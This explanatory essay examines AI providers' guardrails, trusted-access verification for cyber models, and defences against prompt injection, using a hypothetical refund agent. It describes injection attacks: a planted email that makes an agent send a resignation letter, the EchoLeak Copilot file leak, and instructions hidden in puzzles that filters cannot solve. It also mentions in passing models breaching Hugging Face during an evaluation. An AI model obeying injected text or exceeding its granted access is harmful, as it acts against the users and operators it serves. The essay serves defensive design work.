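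OpenAI requires Red customers to use a central company login. By default, software can reach its GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved internet addresses, according to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A stolen access key would be of little use on a thief's own computer, though it might still work from inside the victim's network.

False identities are harder to rule out. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It asks companies for their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants also need evidence such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for reporting a flaw, which is much harder to fake than a company website. The basic check is weaker, and criminals have used bots to pass automated identity checks at other businesses.

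A tester whose identity is genuine could still attack a system without permission or pass the results to somebody else. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for rejecting applicants, including the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or that a third party forces an organisation to grant access. Anthropic also normally keeps approved users' records to look for misuse.

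Strict checks also turn away some honest people. On OpenAI's user forum, one person reported losing Blue access after more than a month because of a technical fault that OpenAI confirmed, then failing the new eligibility check (*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026)). In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes getting Anthropic's approval at once but being rejected by OpenAI after passing its identity check. These complaints are unverified and don't show how common such errors are.

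### Small organisations and emergencies

A clinic with two IT staff could probably qualify for the lowest tiers. Its bigger problem is having to know about the programmes and apply before anything goes wrong. On Anthropic's Team plan, access applies to every user, so the clinic couldn't limit it to the two people who need it, and an attacker who took over a receptionist's account would get the looser guardrails too. Larger customers can assign access by role or project.

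Many small organisations would also hire an outside firm to handle a break-in. Anthropic requires that firm to get separate approval for each service it uses in client work, and aims to complete the process in about a week. OpenAI bars the use of Daybreak for customer-facing work and refers such firms to a partner programme. The clinic's access in a crisis may therefore depend on whether its contractor completed the paperwork months earlier.

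Applying for reduced refusals during an attack is usually too late. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about four days, so if the team had applied when it discovered the intrusion, approval could easily have come after the intruder had finished. Anthropic's programme covered only Opus and Sonnet at the time, so approval would not have unlocked Fable. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Even after approval, reduced refusals are off by default at OpenAI, and on most Anthropic products an administrator has to switch them on.

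A provider could offer temporary access to anyone who reports an emergency and review the case afterwards, much as some hospitals let doctors open a restricted patient record and explain why later. An attacker could invent an emergency as easily as permission to test a system, so this would work best for customers whose identity the provider had already checked, as hospitals do with their doctors.

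Trusted access also doesn't solve the privacy problem. Anthropic's programme normally requires data retention, so a victim would be giving Anthropic logs containing its stolen credentials. Some large customers are exempt, and Anthropic's planned customer-controlled storage should help others.

Rob Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the Hugging Face case and wrote about it for SANS, concludes: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This seems right for the first hours of an incident. But during the weeks of ordinary work before and after, trusted access gives defenders better models than most could run themselves.

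The fallback also depends on governments continuing to allow it. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2. American open-weight models would still have been available, but the company would have had to find a capable one during the intrusion.

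## Can a company rely on its provider's guardrails to protect its own systems?

Hugging Face's security team found its providers' guardrails too strict. Most companies that use AI worry instead about whether those guardrails will keep their own data and systems safe. In June 2026, Ray Canzanese of Netskope argued that they won't, and advised companies to install their own. Netskope sells such guardrails, so each of his complaints needs checking.

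### Netskope's complaints

Canzanese argues that providers design guardrails to stop rivals from copying their models and to limit their own legal exposure, while customers want to protect their secrets and keep out malicious code. Fable 5's classifiers against distillation fit this description, but other measures protect customers as well as the provider. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an automated attacker to turn its browser agent, which clicks and types for a user, against that user. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks.

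He also complains that providers apply one policy to everybody. As a security researcher he needs a model that will handle malicious code, while his colleagues in human resources would be safer with a much stricter one. The complaint is fair for Fable 5, because customers can't adjust its classifiers beyond applying for trusted access. It is less fair to the cloud platforms through which many companies use models, although Canzanese names one of them, Amazon Bedrock. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large, unnamed platforms, all of which let customers change the filters' sensitivity and add their own blocked words and topics. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing products and has no obvious reason to favor the platforms.

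The same study supports his complaint that protection varies. Unit 42 put the same model behind each of the three platforms' filters, chose the strictest settings, and sent 123 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Jailbreak prompts blocked on input, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked on input, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 | 1 |
| Platform 2 | 112 | 6 |
| Platform 3 | 114 | 131 |

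Platform 3 stopped two more attacks than Platform 2 but wrongly blocked 131 harmless prompts, 125 more than Platform 2, and 95 of the 131 were maths questions. Unit 42 finished these tests before March 10, 2025, so the numbers are old, but Cisco still found wide gaps between models in 2026. Canzanese says an organisation may be using more than 100 models and versions at once. A company's own filter would even out the differences, but only for traffic that passes through it. It would miss a contract that an employee pastes into a chatbot on a personal phone.

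Canzanese also objects that providers answer a blocked request with a generic refusal or quietly give a worse answer. A security team then can't see which employees are triggering the guardrail, or whether they kept trying until they got past it. Fable 5 tells users when a weaker model has taken over, but that notice doesn't reach the employer's security team. A company that builds its own application can get much of this information by saving every prompt and answer, including refusals. It still won't learn why the classifier fired, and the provider's filters usually don't cover the other tools and services that an agent uses.

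Canzanese's strongest complaint is that a provider's filter can't stop a secret from leaving the company, because the prompt is already on the provider's servers by the time the filter reads it. What happens to the secret then depends on how long the provider keeps its records, and on the courts. He cites a Delaware case involving the games company Krafton, in which a chief executive's ChatGPT logs helped prove that he meant to breach a contract. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a New York federal judge held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because he had shared them with a third party, Anthropic.

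Netskope's own filters might not have helped in either case. A fixed rule can detect a credit card number or text from a known document, but it may miss a chief executive describing his plans in his own words. Canzanese praises fixed rules because they give the same result every time, whereas providers rely on classifiers that estimate probabilities and that a persistent user can sometimes get past. But Netskope's product also uses language-model classifiers, which have the same weakness. In Young's tests, classifiers of this kind did worse on new prompts.

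One of Canzanese's examples suggests removing access, a different remedy from either kind of filter. He reports that in May 2026 a court convicted an IT worker who had used an AI assistant to help delete 96 government databases. A filter might have blocked the worker's prompts, but someone with access to the databases could have deleted them without AI. Removing that access would have protected the databases whether or not the worker used AI.

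### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Unlike someone who misuses a model to get a harmful result, the user in a prompt injection attack wants something ordinary, and an outsider interferes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model by putting malicious instructions into the conversation.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls a prompt injection indirect when the instructions arrive inside a document, web page or email. An attacker using this method doesn't need an account with the provider, so account bans and identity checks don't affect them.

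David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the weakness by comparing it with an older one in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by setting the command in advance and passing whatever the visitor types as data, which the database never runs.

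A language model receives the company's instructions and any outside material as one run of text and predicts what should come next. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve them, the model may follow it. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions found in documents, or mark the documents as data, but these methods only make the model less likely to follow such instructions.

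Classifiers for harmful content are a poor defence against prompt injection because the injected request is often harmless in itself. In one of OpenAI's tests, the automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. People write resignation letters every day, so the letter contained nothing that a filter for harmful content would block. Sending it was wrong only because the user hadn't asked for it.

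### Can anyone prevent it completely?

David C thinks engineers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker with few rights can trick it into using its greater rights on their behalf. Engineers can fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but he thinks they can't fix it in language models. He recommends making attacks less likely and limiting the damage they can do, and doubts that a language model is suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

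Five months later the NCSC and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States gave similar advice. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

In August 2026, OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year in a row. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

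OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make its top ten based on recorded incidents alone. It attributes the low count to the effort security teams put into defending against such attacks. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals had easier methods or victims didn't recognise what had happened. The attack is at least technically possible. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw cited in UT Austin lecture slides on agent security, let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files.

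OpenAI agreed in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means talking people into helping. These attacks are harder to filter because a plausible story contains no suspicious string of words.

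Filters also have to be cheap enough to run on every message. Red Hat, which sells AI software to businesses, points out in *Beyond guardrails* that an attacker can hide instructions in a puzzle that a small filter can't solve but the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more but would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat regards filters as a safety net for known attacks.

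### A customer-service agent that issues refunds

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent read customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds. Anyone can email the shop, so anyone can put text in front of the model. The provider's content filter can examine that text, but it has no information about the shop's orders.

| What the sender attempts | Provider's content filter | Limit in the shop's own software |
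|---|---|---|
| A well-known phrase for overriding instructions | Often catches it | Holds even if the filter misses it |
| A $900 refund on a $40 order | Can't know the price | Pays no more than the customer paid |
| A refund to a different card | Can't know which card is right | Pays only the original card |
| Another customer's address | May notice an address, can't know whose it is | Opens only the sender's own orders |
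| A false claim that a $40 item arrived broken | Can't know that the claim is false | Limits the loss to $40 |

The limits in the right-hand column work because ordinary program code enforces them, applying the same rule whatever the model writes. Red Hat's principle is that "the model is never the authority." The model may propose an action, but the refund system independently checks whether to allow it.

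Narrow permissions matter most. The shop's programmers shouldn't give the agent a general function for sending money, but they can give it one that accepts only an order number and takes the amount and card from the shop's records. David C recommends a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in a discussion on X: when a model reads something from a person, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer may see their own orders and ask for a refund, so an agent reading the customer's email should be able to do only that. The shop must also confirm the customer's identity outside the model, such as through an account login, because a sender can forge an email address.

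A refund ceiling limits the damage when the other rules fail. If the agent can pay at most *c* per refund and *D* per day, and *n* fraudulent emails succeed each day, then

loss ≤ min(n × c, D) × days until someone notices

With a $50 ceiling, a $1,000 daily limit and three days before anyone notices, the shop can lose at most $3,000, however many emails fool the model. The shop can calculate this maximum without knowing how often the model fails, which is hard to measure with jailbreak tests.

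For larger refunds, the agent can prepare the case and leave the decision to an employee. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want human approval for high-impact actions. Logging helps staff notice an attack sooner. David C advises companies to consider recording the model's full input and output and its use of tools, and to watch for failed calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of rejected refunds may reveal it before it works.

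### What the limits cost, and where they fail

These limits make the agent less useful. If 30 of the shop's 200 daily refund requests exceed $50 and an employee needs four minutes for each, approvals take two hours a day. Customers whose card has expired or who want a replacement sent to a new address also have to wait for a person. A customer who writes from a work email address about an order placed with a personal one may not get an automatic answer.

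More general agents lose much more capability under Willison and Bista's rule. An assistant that reads any email and then books travel, pays invoices or changes files is attractive because it combines access to outside text with powerful tools, but under the rule it couldn't use those tools after reading a stranger's message. The Record reports that someone who proposed a rule of this kind acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

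CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zürich, is meant to recover some of that usefulness by using two models. In the shop, a planning model would receive only the company's instructions and write a short program to find the order number in the email, look up the order, check the refund rules and pay the refund. A second model, with no access to tools, would read the email and fill in the order number and the reason. An attacker could then falsify those details but couldn't add a step, such as sending the customer list elsewhere. Red Hat reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in some tests, but that agents built this way complete somewhat fewer tasks. The design suits refunds, where the steps hardly change, better than jobs where the email determines the next step.

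The limits can also fail. A criminal with many customer accounts could make a steady income from $40 refunds, which fall below the ceiling. An attacker can also use up the daily limit each morning, which prevents honest customers from getting their money back. Approval works badly if the employee sees only the agent's summary, since the attacker may have influenced that too. The employee needs enough time to read the order record and the original email.

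Permissions may also be wider than the company thinks. In a hypothetical example from the agencies' guidance, the owner of a support agent checked its access only once, when the system started. An attacker took over a scheduling add-on, the agent kept relying on the old approvals, and the attacker went on to reach neighbouring agents that handled billing and refunds. Checking permission on each request would have stopped much of this. Logs can also be misleading, because a hijacked agent's actions appear under a trusted name. In the refund case, the log should also record which email the agent read before it acted.

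A permission rule also can't control what the agent writes. A fooled agent might promise a customer a $900 refund that the payment system then blocks.

### Why use the provider's guardrails anyway

A shop with 12 employees can set a refund ceiling, but it can't train a model to resist prompt injection. OpenAI trained its agent to do so by repeatedly running an automated attacker against a simulated copy of it. The attacker had access to reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show outsiders. It found ways to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, including methods that human testers had missed. OpenAI then released the improved agent to every Atlas user. Customers get this protection without doing anything, and the provider can keep improving it as attacks change.

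Guardrails and outside limits also work well together because guardrails reduce the share of attacks that succeed, while outside limits reduce the loss from each success. The shop's expected loss is roughly the number of malicious emails, times the share that fool the agent, times the loss from each success. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 malicious emails a year, the provider's protections cut the share that succeed from 5% to 1%, and a successful fraud costs $900 without a ceiling and $50 with one.

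| | Without the provider's protections | With them |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| $50 ceiling | $2,500 | $500 |

The ceiling helps more in this example, but the shop loses least with both. If an attacker finds wording that works every time, the 1% rate no longer applies, and 1,000 emails could cost the shop $50,000 even with the ceiling. The daily limit and prompt detection would then matter most. A company can welcome the provider's low failure rate for reducing ordinary losses, but it should set its own limits as though the rate were 100%.

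The provider's other guardrails also help the shop. Refusal training makes it less likely that a bored visitor can get the shop's assistant to write abuse or weapon instructions under the shop's name. These guardrails rarely interfere with the shop's business, since few of its customers have a legitimate reason to discuss exploit code.

### Who is responsible when the agent is fooled

Providers leave much of the responsibility to customers. In its post on Atlas, OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need, check each confirmation request carefully, and avoid broad instructions, such as to review their email and take whatever action is needed. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* criticises the company for comparing prompt injection to scams, because the comparison shifts responsibility to users for a flaw that only OpenAI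 can fix technically. The criticism is fair about the model, but OpenAI can't know how large a refund the shop can afford to lose or which employee should approve it, so the customer has to decide those things.

In their contracts, suppliers of online services commonly promise little about results and cap what they owe, often at about a year's fees. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 followed this pattern, and left customers to judge whether the output suited their purpose and needed human review. If a shop pays $6,000 a year and loses $20,000 because its AI agent is fooled, a cap of one year's fees would leave it at least $14,000 short, even if it could prove the provider was at fault. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. Any company relying on a guardrail should check whether its contract promises a particular level of protection or only access to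 the service.

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a business relying on guardrails alone exposes itself to significant liability. Their article appeared on the website of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, and all three work for Luminos.AI, which has a commercial interest in AI risk management. They write that guardrails catch predefined kinds of bad content, but legal trouble usually depends on context. An AI system can give misleading financial advice, reveal one user's confidential information to another or treat a protected group unfairly without using a banned word.

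Burt and colleagues describe guardrails as mostly simple filters, which is out of date for providers that use classifiers to check whole exchanges. Their argument still holds, because Fable 5's classifiers are designed to detect cyberattacks and dangerous biology, not unfair refund decisions. If the shop's agent rejected more complaints from customers who wrote in poor English, the provider's guardrails probably wouldn't detect it. Burt and colleagues recommend testing how a system treats ordinary users as well as hostile ones, and asking what evidence shows that its guardrails work and what happens when they fail.

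They cite no judgment against a company that relied on guardrails, but a small Canadian case lends some support to the same conclusion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By that reasoning, the shop might be liable for a refund its agent promised, at least if the customer reasonably relied on the promise.

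If someone tricked the shop's agent into revealing other customers' addresses, the shop would have trouble arguing that the leak was unforeseeable, since the NCSC, OWASP and OpenAI have all published warnings. Under the Hand formula, a rule that lets the agent open only the sender's own orders costs very little compared with the harm it prevents. A court could therefore find the shop careless for omitting the rule, however good the provider's guardrails were.
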